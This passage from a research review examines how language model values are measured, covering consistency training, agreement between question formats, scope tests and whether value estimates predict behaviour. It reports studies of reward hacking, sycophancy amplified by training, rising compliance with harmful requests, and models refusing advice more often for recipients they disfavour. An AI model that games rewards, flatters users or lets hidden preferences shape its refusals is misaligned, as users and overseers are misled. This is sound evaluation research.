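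Training can turn a preference for an answer's position into a value in the same way. If every template for the religion question lists "very important" first, training on the vote can teach the model to choose that answer wherever it appears. A later test with balanced order would not reveal that the answer began as a preference for the first position. Balancing the order before the vote prevents this, because a model that always picks the first of two options then splits its votes evenly and the method skips the question.

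A developer may want to change the model so that users who ask about white lies in different words get the same advice. This could be an improvement if the developer has good reasons for the chosen answer. A researcher studying the trained model should measure it as a new model, on wordings that the training didn't use. Comparing the average answer over those wordings before and after training would show whether the model only became more consistent or also changed its position. The training studies described here measure accuracy, bias and misbehaviour, but don't report that comparison for values.

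### When training reinforces a bad answer

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether consistency training reduces or worsens existing faults. They used *model organisms*, models deliberately given a particular fault so that researchers can study it. After fine-tuning a model to show a fault, they compared how often the fault appeared before and after applying a consistency method. They made 108 model organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and ran 602 experiments with seven consistency methods.

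The faults were:

- *reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- *emergent misalignment*: broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice;
- *spurious correlations*: relying on accidental cues in restaurant reviews;
- *sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

The table shows the share of runs in which each fault became less common and the average change, in percentage points, for Chua and colleagues' output-level method and Irpan and colleagues' activation-level method.

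| Fault | Runs with a decrease | Output-level | Activation-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training therefore reduced two of the faults, made sycophancy worse in most runs, and had no consistent effect on spurious correlations. The increase in sycophancy was clear for the activation-level method, where sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. For the output-level method it fell in 7 of 20, so the increase there could be due to chance.

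These results look like the reverse of those of Chua and colleagues, who greatly reduced sycophancy with the same output-level method. The difference probably comes from the answers the models were trained to copy. An ordinary model's answer to a plain prompt usually isn't sycophantic, so training the model to give the same answer to other prompts helps. The model organisms were already sycophantic, often even on plain prompts, as Africa and Mani point out. Training therefore spread the sycophancy to other prompts.

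They propose that consistency training removes behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacks varied greatly. In support, they report that the labels from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence, because it compares two models rather than different prompts.

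Much of the effect may come from training a model on its own replies, whatever rule selects them. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of several replies makes a fault more or less common depending on whether high-scoring replies have it more or less often. But in their data, the scores barely predicted the faults. A control that trained on one unselected reply per prompt also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points with this control but rose by 7.8 points with a method in which the model revises its own draft. Selecting or revising replies therefore seems to cause the increase in sycophancy.

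It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary chat models. In the comparison of Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned ones. The faults were artificial, language models judged many of the replies, and the largest models had only one run per condition. The results show that consistency training can entrench a fault, but not how often it would do so in a model already trained to be helpful and honest.

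Consistency training also changed behaviour it did not target. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A value profile from before the training may therefore be out of date even on topics that the training never touched.

The same asymmetry between brittle and stable answers applies to value questions. If a model endorses something cruel under two of twenty wordings, a majority vote would probably remove the endorsement, but if it does so under eighteen, the vote would extend the endorsement to all twenty. A bad answer that the model gives under every wording would stay unchanged.

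### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency despite such risks. Their main argument is that standard training scores each reply separately, while many faults only become visible when one compares replies. A reply that agrees with the user's politics may look reasonable until one sees the opposite reply to a user with opposite politics. They argue that more data of the usual kind won't reliably fix this, because it includes nothing about how the model's replies should relate to one another.

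They define a function that equals 0 when a set of replies is consistent and −1 when it is not, and add its average to an ordinary training objective:

> maximise: ordinary objective + λ × average consistency

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective can be a reward for helpful answers or a penalty for moving away from the original model. It prevents trivial solutions, such as a model that avoids contradicting itself by never committing to anything. For values, the penalty would discourage an extreme change from 0.70 to 1.00, but the result would still depend on λ.

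A model that is consistent in this sense should reject one of two contradictory statements if it accepts the other, so consistency doesn't always mean giving the same answer. A model trained only on paraphrases can appear consistent by agreeing with everything. Adding reverse-keyed items to the training set could address this, because a model that accepted both a statement and its opposite would lose reward.

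One objection is that someone still has to decide which replies count as consistent. Pres and colleagues respond that checking whether two replies fit together is easier than writing the right reply. This works well for facts and arithmetic. For a value question, agreeing that "yes" and "no" conflict doesn't settle which answer the model should be trained to give, and that choice determines the new model's values.

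They acknowledge that strict consistency could make models too rigid, and say they don't want perfectly consistent models. For users with different values, they propose that replies should agree within a group that shares a set of principles but can differ between groups whose principles conflict. This would keep some of the meaningful variation across contexts that a single majority vote would erase.

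Pres and colleagues cite the finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, and their position is closer to Africa and Mani's than the two papers' titles suggest. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before the training and testing for harmful behaviour afterwards, while Pres and colleagues want a second objective during the training itself. Pres and colleagues report no new experiments, so it remains unknown whether the second objective would keep such faults from becoming entrenched, or how it would change a model's answers about religion, abortion or white lies.

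## Whether different question formats give the same estimate

A model can give consistent answers in one question format and equally consistent but different answers in another. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same thing. Two formats have it if they rank values or models similarly after the researcher averages each format's results over its prompt variants. Averaging reduces noise, and noisy measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Some formats are noisier than others. For example, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that wording moderately affected models' self-reported values but hardly affected their choices in value-guided decision tasks.

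Two question formats can agree on how each model ranks values but disagree on how the models compare on a given value. Suppose model A rates honesty 4.6 out of 5 and loyalty 3.1, while model B rates them 4.4 and 3.0. In dilemmas between the two values, A picks the honest action 70% of the time and B 80%. Both formats put honesty above loyalty for both models, but A looks more honest in the ratings and B looks more honest in the choices. Similarly, in Hung's data, some pairs of instruments ranked outcomes almost identically on average, yet most of the differences between models depended on the instrument.

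### Forced and open answers

Much of the early doubt that different question formats give the same estimate came from a political questionnaire. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. The test uses 62 statements to place respondents on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models had told the model to pick one of these answers.

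Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out. Four of their ten models, all now obsolete, never picked an option, and the most compliant one, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, the models argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22 and refused to answer in only six. When Röttger and colleagues asked for open-ended answers, the models' positions changed again.

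Ordinary sensitivity to wording may explain part of this change. Small changes to the opening question moved Mistral and GPT-3.5 on the test's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions.

Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defends the test by citing a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way politically across questionnaires. A finding that a model is left of centre may therefore hold across questionnaires even if its exact position changes. But agreement among questionnaires is weak evidence about what a model will write in free text.

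### Choices and long answers

Moore and colleagues found that most models were less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) asked whether short and long answers imply the same priorities among values. They tested five families of small models on DailyDilemmas, a dataset of 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each. The dataset lists which of 301 values are behind each action.

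In the short format, the model chose an action. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its strongest values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. Values that first appeared earlier, on average, scored higher.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, although the correlation was somewhat stronger for instruction-tuned models than for base models. The scores from 10 and 20 arguments were also more similar to each other than either was to the scores from five.

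The scoring rules may explain some of the disagreement. For the short answers, Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, a rating system for team games, and treated the values behind each action as a team. Every value starts at 25, and a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. In their worked example, a team of five values beats a team of two, and the ratings move by only 0.013 because the larger team was already rated higher. A team of three then beats a team of four, and the ratings move by about 4.5. A value's score therefore depends on how many values the dataset lists for each action.

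The rule for long answers ignores how often a value appears. A value that appears only once, in the first argument, ranks above honesty even if honesty appears in hundreds of answers, usually in the second argument. Because the two scores are calculated so differently, they could correlate weakly even for a model with one consistent set of priorities.

### The same situations in four formats

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, made a closer comparison by using the same situations in every format. They took 5,144 situations from four datasets, including DailyDilemmas, Value Portrait and the ambiguous half of MoralChoice. They gave them to 35 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Twenty were instruction-tuned and 15 were base models. The formats were:

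- *rating*: the model sees one response to the situation and says how much it is "like me", in six steps;
- *choice*: it picks between two responses, shown in both orders;
- *free text*: it writes what should be done and why;
- *own answer*: it chooses between its own free text and a ready-made response, again in both orders.

Each configuration also completed the PVQ-40, a longer questionnaire that is related to the one behind Value Portrait and measures the same ten basic values. Software labelled the values that each response supports or opposes. Chetvergov and colleagues then correlated each model's ranking of the ten values between formats.

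| Formats compared | Configurations with usable data | Median rank correlation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choice and free text | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Rating and free text | 18 | 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Questionnaire and free text | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The bottom row compares different items as well as different formats. The questionnaire asks how much the model resembles people with certain goals, while the free-text responses answer questions about particular situations, so Chetvergov and colleagues expected a low correlation. Didenko and colleagues nevertheless cite the row as evidence of almost no agreement, and as a reason for GYROval to use a single format.

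Their published averages suggest that the items matter a lot. The questionnaire and the ratings of situations have nearly the same format, since in both, the model rates how much something is like itself. Yet the rank correlation between their average profiles is only 0.10, about as low as the 0.15 between the questionnaire and free text. Conformity, for example, ranks ninth on the questionnaire but first in the ratings. These averages cover partly different sets of models, so the figures are rough, but free text can't fully explain the 0.04.

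The free-text profile also depends on the software that labels the answers. The main scorer found no value in 47% of the answers and ranked universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ninth. When Chetvergov and colleagues ran a different classifier on the same extracted passages, universalism came first. The two classifiers measure different things, because the main one scores whether a text supports a value and the other only whether the value is present. Even so, a disagreement between free text and a questionnaire may come from the scorer. Ratings and choices share one set of labels for the ready-made responses, so a labelling mistake affects both profiles, which may help explain why those two agree most closely.

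One way to compare ratings with choices without using labels is to check whether a model chooses the response it rated higher. The ten configurations that met all of the study's criteria typically did so about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3.6 27B reached 86%. Eighteen of the 35 configurations, mostly base models, gave too few valid answers for this test.

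The own-answer format gave the most uniform result. On a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to 1 (always the model's own), the median was 0.79, and all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own text. This could mean that models apply the same priorities when writing and choosing, or that they prefer fuller answers, since their own answers include reasons while many of the ready-made responses only name an action.

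Chetvergov and colleagues used one prompt wording per format, at temperature zero, and balanced only the order of the options. Their correlations therefore reflect sensitivity to wording as well as differences between formats. Averaging over several wordings would probably raise the correlations, but these data don't show by how much.

### Different things or a biased format

If two formats still disagree after proper averaging, they may be measuring different things. A rating shows whether a model finds a response acceptable, a choice shows what it gives up when values conflict, and free text shows which considerations it raises unprompted. Or they may be measuring the same thing, but with at least one adding bias from a preference for options in a certain position, a tendency to agree, or a scorer that misses a value.

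More wordings can't decide between these explanations, but other tests can:

| Test | If the formats measure different things | If one format adds bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a suspected bias, such as a fixed option order | The gap stays | The gap shrinks |
| Compare the gap across unrelated values | It depends on what each value is about | It follows features of the format, such as scale direction |
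| Ask about options with no meaningful difference | No lean appears | The same lean appears |
| Compare both formats with behaviour | Each predicts the tasks most like it | The less biased one predicts better in general |

The existing evidence partly supports each explanation. The models in Röttger and colleagues' study mostly argued both sides when not forced to choose. A forced answer instead measures which side the model picks under pressure. Slot preference can't fully explain the gap between choices and free text in *STONIC*, because that study presented every pair in both orders. But the change in universalism's rank shows how much a scorer can contribute to such a gap.

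Written answers and ratings can agree closely when the items match. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o scored ten recent models' written answers to a values questionnaire, and its scores correlated at 0.874 on average with the models' own ratings. This was a check on GPT-4o as a judge rather than a full comparison of formats, so the correlation would probably be lower if the written answers and ratings came from different situations.

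The effect of forced choice seems to vary, so a standard correction for it is unlikely to work. According to the review by Didenko and colleagues, one study found stronger cultural alignment when models could answer freely. In spot checks of the CDEval benchmark, however, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither option, so a forced choice would have created a preference that the text didn't express.

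### Checks that need no true answer

When two formats give different estimates, neither can be used to establish whether the other is correct. Economists have the same problem when they value goods that aren't sold, such as cleaner rivers. In *stated-preference* surveys, they ask people whether they would vote for a policy at a given cost, and test whether the answers change as they should. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose using these tests on language models.

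The best known is the *scope test*. If policy B delivers everything that policy A does and more, then

> value of B ≥ value of A

As long as the extra part of B isn't harmful, an answer that puts A above B must contain an error or noise, and the researcher can tell this without knowing either value.

Alexander and Kling used a published American survey about water quality. They told six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to advise a household of four and to end with a yes or no vote on a policy funded by an annual tax over five years. They chose the role of adviser because people may have unusual preferences, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake. They collected ten votes for each combination of nine policies, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three incomes. They estimated willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer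 than half of the votes were yes.

This estimate makes sense only if support falls as the tax rises. With a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, including those with a tax of $3,000 a year. At that tax, GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time, while support from the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, fell to 0% and 8%.

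There were two kinds of scope test. The first compared a policy that cleaned up all waters to a high standard with one that stopped at a lower standard. The lower standard received the higher value in only one comparison, and the difference was within noise. The second compared a policy covering the home watershed with one covering a region about 25 times larger that contained it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison of the second kind that had a usable result, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. At an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued one improvement at an estimated $919 for the whole region and $1,620 for the home watershed alone.

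Passing the test is only weak evidence of good judgement. A model that votes yes at every tax level can't fail, because the levels stop at $3,000 and neither policy gets a value. The test also checks only the direction of a change. For one improvement, a fitted curve put Sonnet 5's value at $1,155 for the home watershed and $1,463 for the region, which is 27% more for an area 25 times as large. The original human respondents did no better, averaging $316 and $300, although those figures combine home watersheds of different sizes. Matching people would therefore be a poor test of whether a model's answers are coherent.

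The same study found a large gap between formats. When Alexander and Kling asked an open-ended question about the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's answers ranged from $400 to $1,200. In the yes-or-no format, Haiku accepted $3,000 every time, even though the household was poorer ($75,000 instead of $100,000).

In the price test, these two models' votes barely responded to price, so they can't measure how much a policy is worth, and the yes-or-no format looks biased for these models. The models may tend to say yes, or they may tend to pick the second option, which was always "Yes". Alexander and Kling plan to swap the order. The open answers aren't a safe replacement, because letting the model reason first multiplied Haiku's figures by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

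A researcher could write similar tests for other values. If a model accepts a white lie to spare a friend slight embarrassment, it should be at least as willing to accept the same lie to spare the friend serious distress, other things being equal. If acceptance falls as the distress grows, the question format is suspect. If acceptance stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may reject all lies on principle or may be ignoring the details.

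Many values don't have such a clear ordering. Libovický instead uses a *self-correlation distance*, which compares the correlations between a model's answers to different questions with those between people's answers. He found that a model can match people's average answers well without matching these correlations. This check needs human data, and it assumes that a coherent model's values would be related to one another as people's are.

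Coherent answers can still be wrong, as Alexander and Kling stress. A model could pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every theoretical test that gave a usable result, but at an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times those of the human respondents, and Terra's about six times.

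## Whether value estimates predict what models choose

Coherence checks can expose a faulty answer, but they can't show whether a value estimate holds outside the questionnaire. To find out, a researcher has to use the estimate to predict something else about the model. Studies have tried this with three kinds of outcome, each further from the questionnaire than the last:

- *ratings of described actions*: how much the model approves of what someone does in a short scenario;
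- *choices in written dilemmas*: which action the model picks for a described situation;
- *conduct in tasks*: what the model does while it is working on something, such as advising a user or answering reading questions.

A dilemma is still a question about behaviour, since a model that chooses "report the fraud" hasn't reported anything.

If these predictions are weak because wording adds random error, averaging over prompt variants should improve them. It therefore matters whether each study averaged its estimates, and over what.

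### Ratings of described actions

Shen and colleagues, who compared token probabilities, whole-answer scores and sampled answers, also ran the most direct test of whether value estimates predict choices. They had GPT-4 Turbo write ten everyday situations for each survey question, each with two actions that reflect opposing values. In one situation for the question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the home, and the two actions are to prepare a room or to suggest a nearby assisted living facility. GPT-4 then removed situations that seemed unrealistic or irrelevant to the value.

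The test had three steps:

1. Estimate the model's answer distribution for the survey question, averaged over three prompt styles and three versions of the options.
2. Add up the probability at each end of the scale. A model might put 0.7 on the side where family is important and 0.3 on the other.
3. Ask the model to rate each action separately, and correlate the ratings with these probabilities.

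In most cases, Shen and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The highest, about 0.4, came from sampled text answers for two Qwen models. Some smaller models and models that follow instructions poorly had no significant correlation, or a negative one. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.4 accounts for 16%.

These estimates already incorporated much of what earlier sections recommend, so sensitivity to those prompt styles and option changes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The actions may be part of the problem. Someone who cares deeply about family could reasonably prefer a good facility nearby, and the researchers did not check every example by hand. They also told GPT-4 Turbo to make all the actions appropriate and ethical. A model might therefore rate both actions 8 out of 10, regardless of its answer about family. A forced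 choice between the two might have shown a stronger link.

### From a questionnaire to dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* used choices instead of ratings. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as careers, money and relationships. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible actions for each request, one for each of the ten basic values in the PVQ-40 questionnaire. The researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each and gave them to ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

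The models also completed the PVQ-40 ten times in each of five prompt versions, with the items in a new random order every time. Even with each questionnaire profile averaged over these 50 runs, the correlation between the profile and the values behind the chosen actions was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 human participants, so a weak link between the two measures is not unique to language models.

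Both correlations are calculated across only ten values. If we treat those ten as a sample, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models did not narrow it much, because they behaved almost identically in the dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. There were therefore also almost no differences between models for the questionnaire to predict. Even Gemini, whose questionnaire profile was unlike the others', made nearly the same choices.

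The average human profile in the dilemmas also correlated at 0.99 with the models'. This close agreement may have arisen because the actions written for benevolence were better advice than those written for power, and nearly all the people and models picked them for that reason. If so, the choices measure the quality of the options as well as the values of the chooser.

Models seem to understand how values relate to actions. When the researchers named a value and asked for the action that best expressed it, four of the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power. They gave the models questionnaires about helping, donating and everyday behaviour, and a game about giving to charity. The links between values and these outcomes resembled those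 in human studies. This shows how models act on a value they have been assigned, but not whether a value estimate predicts their behaviour when nobody has assigned one.

### Stated and revealed priorities

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked whether models' stated priorities among values match their choices when those values conflict. They derived 16 values from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 3,000 dilemmas, most of them about risks from advanced AI. In one, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients.

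Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action. Whenever a model chose an action, its values counted as beating those behind the other action. The researchers converted these wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, to get each model's *revealed* ranking of values.

The *stated* ranking came from asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions such as "Which is more important to uphold: privacy or care?" Every pair of values appeared in both orders and in five templates, for a total of 1,200 questions, so the estimate averages over wording and order. The rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With 16 values, neither figure differs reliably from zero, so the stated ranking did not predict the revealed ranking or its reverse.

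More careful wording would probably not have closed the gap. When Chiu and colleagues added a definition of each value, the stated rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.976 and 0.991 between the two versions.

The largest mismatch was privacy, which both models ranked 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. The models may give privacy more weight than their stated rankings indicate, but the revealed ranking also depends on which labels appear together. If privacy tends to be attached to the cautious action, a model that always chooses the cautious action will rank privacy near the top without giving it any special weight.

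### Predicting choices from other choices

Value estimates predict a model's choices much better when they are derived from choices of the same kind. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, which balances out any preference for the first or second position but doesn't average over paraphrases.

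They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and

> probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a standardised difference into a probability. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1) = 0.84. Such a model fits well only if the choices form a consistent ranking. The larger models came close to one. They preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in less than 1% of sampled triples, whereas random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of them.

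In a later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. Accuracy averaged 94.4% and was at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the same preferences in models' internal activations, in work on what they call functional wellbeing. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they fitted utilities to models' choices and then trained probes, which are simple predictors that take the activations as input. The probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the preferences are more than an artefact of the output text.

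All three results show that a model's choices between described outcomes are consistent enough for some of them to predict others. This is a demanding test of consistency that many human respondents might fail, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would act differently to bring about an outcome with a higher utility.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

The most informative study of model behavior is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 possible donation recipients. They asked about each of the 2,556 pairs five times, balanced the order, and calculated Elo ratings. As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single reply, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers did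 not average over paraphrases.

They tested behaviour in separate conversations, so a model could not simply be repeating a preference it had just expressed.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
| --- | --- |
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give such advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
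| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear relation in two |
| Completing multi-step tasks for a recipient's benefit | no detectable difference |

The first row barely counts as a prediction, because asking which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should choose. The advice even correlated more closely with the pairwise preferences than the model's direct ranking did. The prompt also included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have made models more likely to use their own preferences.

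Refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer and found that all five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they preferred less. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing, describing the choice as a personal decision in 96 to 99% of refusals involving their most preferred recipients, compared with 51 to 61% for their least preferred.

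The accuracy results show why a correlation should be reported with an effect size. On BoolQ, a reading test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one model's accuracy correlated with its preferences at 0.64. But its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The model's preferences predicted the order of its scores fairly well, but the differences in accuracy were too small for a user to notice.

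In the multi-step tasks, the models used tools to answer research questions and solve hacking challenges. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite and found no effect, but note that the test was too small to detect a weak one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences when a user needs a task done. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that shape what a model recommends but not how hard it works.

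Measuring task success may also miss preferences that affect how long a model keeps trying. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task led to a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive the money. Such a preference might not change a model's score on a short task.

### Longer conversations and harmful requests

The work of Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, begins with free-text replies instead of choices between options. They used an existing set of 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. An automated grader had scored every reply from 0 to 6 on both values. They treated each request as a contest between the values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which

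> probability that value 1 beats value 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength 1 − strength 2))

The ranking method includes a term for requests phrased to favour one of the values, which corrects for some of the effect of wording. It also averages over many different requests per value, but not over rewordings of the same request.

The rankings predicted replies that weren't used to fit them much better for some models than for others. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

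Hua and colleagues tested longer conversations with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in which one AI system questions another over many turns. They chose 20 pairs of values and ran each four times. They describe the agreement with the rankings as strong for most models. Predictions for GPT-4.1-mini were less accurate, probably because the differences in strength between its values were generally smaller. For example, both GPT-4.1-mini and Grok 4 ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but the difference was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok 4. These correspond to probabilities of 85% and over 99.9% that the model favors dramatic craft.

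The test was favourable because it included only the four models whose rankings had predicted replies well, and only pairs of values on which the models showed strong preferences. Hua and colleagues call their work an interim note, and 20 pairs can't support precise claims. Still, even a rough success is worth noting because the outcome being predicted was a conversation rather than another multiple-choice answer.

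Hua and colleagues' value rankings did not predict refusals. They rephrased borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values, for instance by presenting a request to Grok 4 as a matter of academic excellence. Overall, this made no difference to the refusal rate. The one exception was Grok 4 on a set of questions written by Claude (*p* = 0.02), but with several comparisons, that result could easily be chance. Hua and colleagues suspect that training gives models something like fixed rules about refusals, which override their other values.

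Chiu and colleagues did find that value rankings were related to how models handle harmful requests, but across models rather than within one. They compared the revealed rankings of 28 models with those models' published scores on HarmBench, which uses automated attacks to test whether a model will help with things like cybercrime. Models that gave more weight to privacy, truthfulness or respect tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those that gave more weight to care, learning or sustainability tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

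HarmBench is very different from the dilemmas, so a correlation with it is more interesting than one between two sets of dilemmas. But of the 16 values tested, only sustainability would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for multiple tests. Many of the models also come from the same families. A company's thorough safety training might give its models both a high rank for privacy and a good HarmBench score, without one causing the other.

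Chiu and colleagues also report links between values and risky behaviour within the dilemmas. Actions labelled with creativity were 2.89 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, while those labelled with truthfulness were only 0.22 times as likely. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels, and an action labelled as truthful is unlikely to be labelled as deceptive too, whichever model chooses it. These ratios therefore describe the dilemmas more than they test whether a model's values predict its choices.

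### When preferences don't become incentives

If a model's fitted utilities guided its behavior, it should try harder when the reward is an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this after fitting the utilities. It found that preferences failed to become incentives, a result described in its subtitle as a "utility–behavior gap".

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about what appears to be the same research, reports that most of the fitted preferences were sensible, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. But the models also valued atheists and Muslims much more than Christians, and people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe. Such a bias would be alarming if it affected how models treat users. To test this, the researchers offered outcomes as incentives in a competition.

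Games offer another way to compare preferences with actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to elicitation questions, then used those preferences to predict the results of games with payoffs for the model, its partner and the environment. It tested the predictions only on the final round, where there are no later moves to plan for, so differences in foresight could not explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The size of the error for the partner's and the environment's payoffs depended on the game and the model.

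### Choices or self-ratings

Chiu and colleagues argue that researchers should infer values from what models choose, partly because these estimates are more consistent than those based on what models say. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, the priorities revealed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices scored 0.762 and its stated priorities scored 0.550. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.692 and 0.629. The comparison mixes two kinds of variation, because the revealed rankings came from five contexts, such as healthcare and education, and the stated rankings came from five question templates.

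More importantly, the stated priorities were also measured with forced choices. A question like "Privacy or care?" requires a choice, as a dilemma does, but describes no concrete situation. The comparison is therefore between abstract and concrete questions, and it doesn't show that choosing works better than rating.

Self-reports can also predict choices well when the questions are concrete. Slama and colleagues found that a direct ranking gave nearly the same result as thousands of pairwise choices. In *STONIC*, models usually chose the response they had rated higher.

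Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The models had to identify the situations in which the behaviour was most common. Given only a description of the situation, models asked for a rate made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.09 when the situation was presented as a conflict between the model's stated values, and 0.22 when models were asked which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour.

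So comparing two situations helped, though 0.22 is still weak. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a comparison doesn't require the model to admit to bad behaviour, which many direct answers flatly denied. But comparisons had no advantage once the question was specific enough. When the models saw the exact test questions, asking for a rate (0.24) did as well as asking for a comparison (0.22).

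Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad personality traits predict specific behaviours only weakly, even in humans. They report that measures based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about a person's intention to do one particular thing, predict human behaviour considerably better. So when a broad trait fails to predict a model's behaviour, that may be more because the question is broad than because the model is incoherent.

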